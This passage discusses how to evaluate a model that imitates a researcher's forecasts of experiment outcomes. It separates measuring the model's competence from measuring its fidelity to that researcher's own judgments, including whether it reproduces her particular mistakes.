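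The study measures competence. It doesn't include any individual's decisions, so it can't measure personal fidelity, as Xu and colleagues use the term. A perfect copy of a researcher who forecasts badly would score badly, and a model that forecast better than Vogt would have to make different forecasts from hers.

Kanke suggests giving human researchers the same budget to spend on experiments, as a baseline. If Vogt took part and ranked the same proposals before anyone ran them, comparing the model's rankings with the results would measure its competence, and comparing them with Vogt's would measure its fidelity. Agreement with Vogt wouldn't by itself show fidelity, because two good forecasters agree when both are right. A better test of fidelity would be whether, on the experiments Vogt misjudged, the model imitating her made the same mistakes more often than a model imitating someone else.
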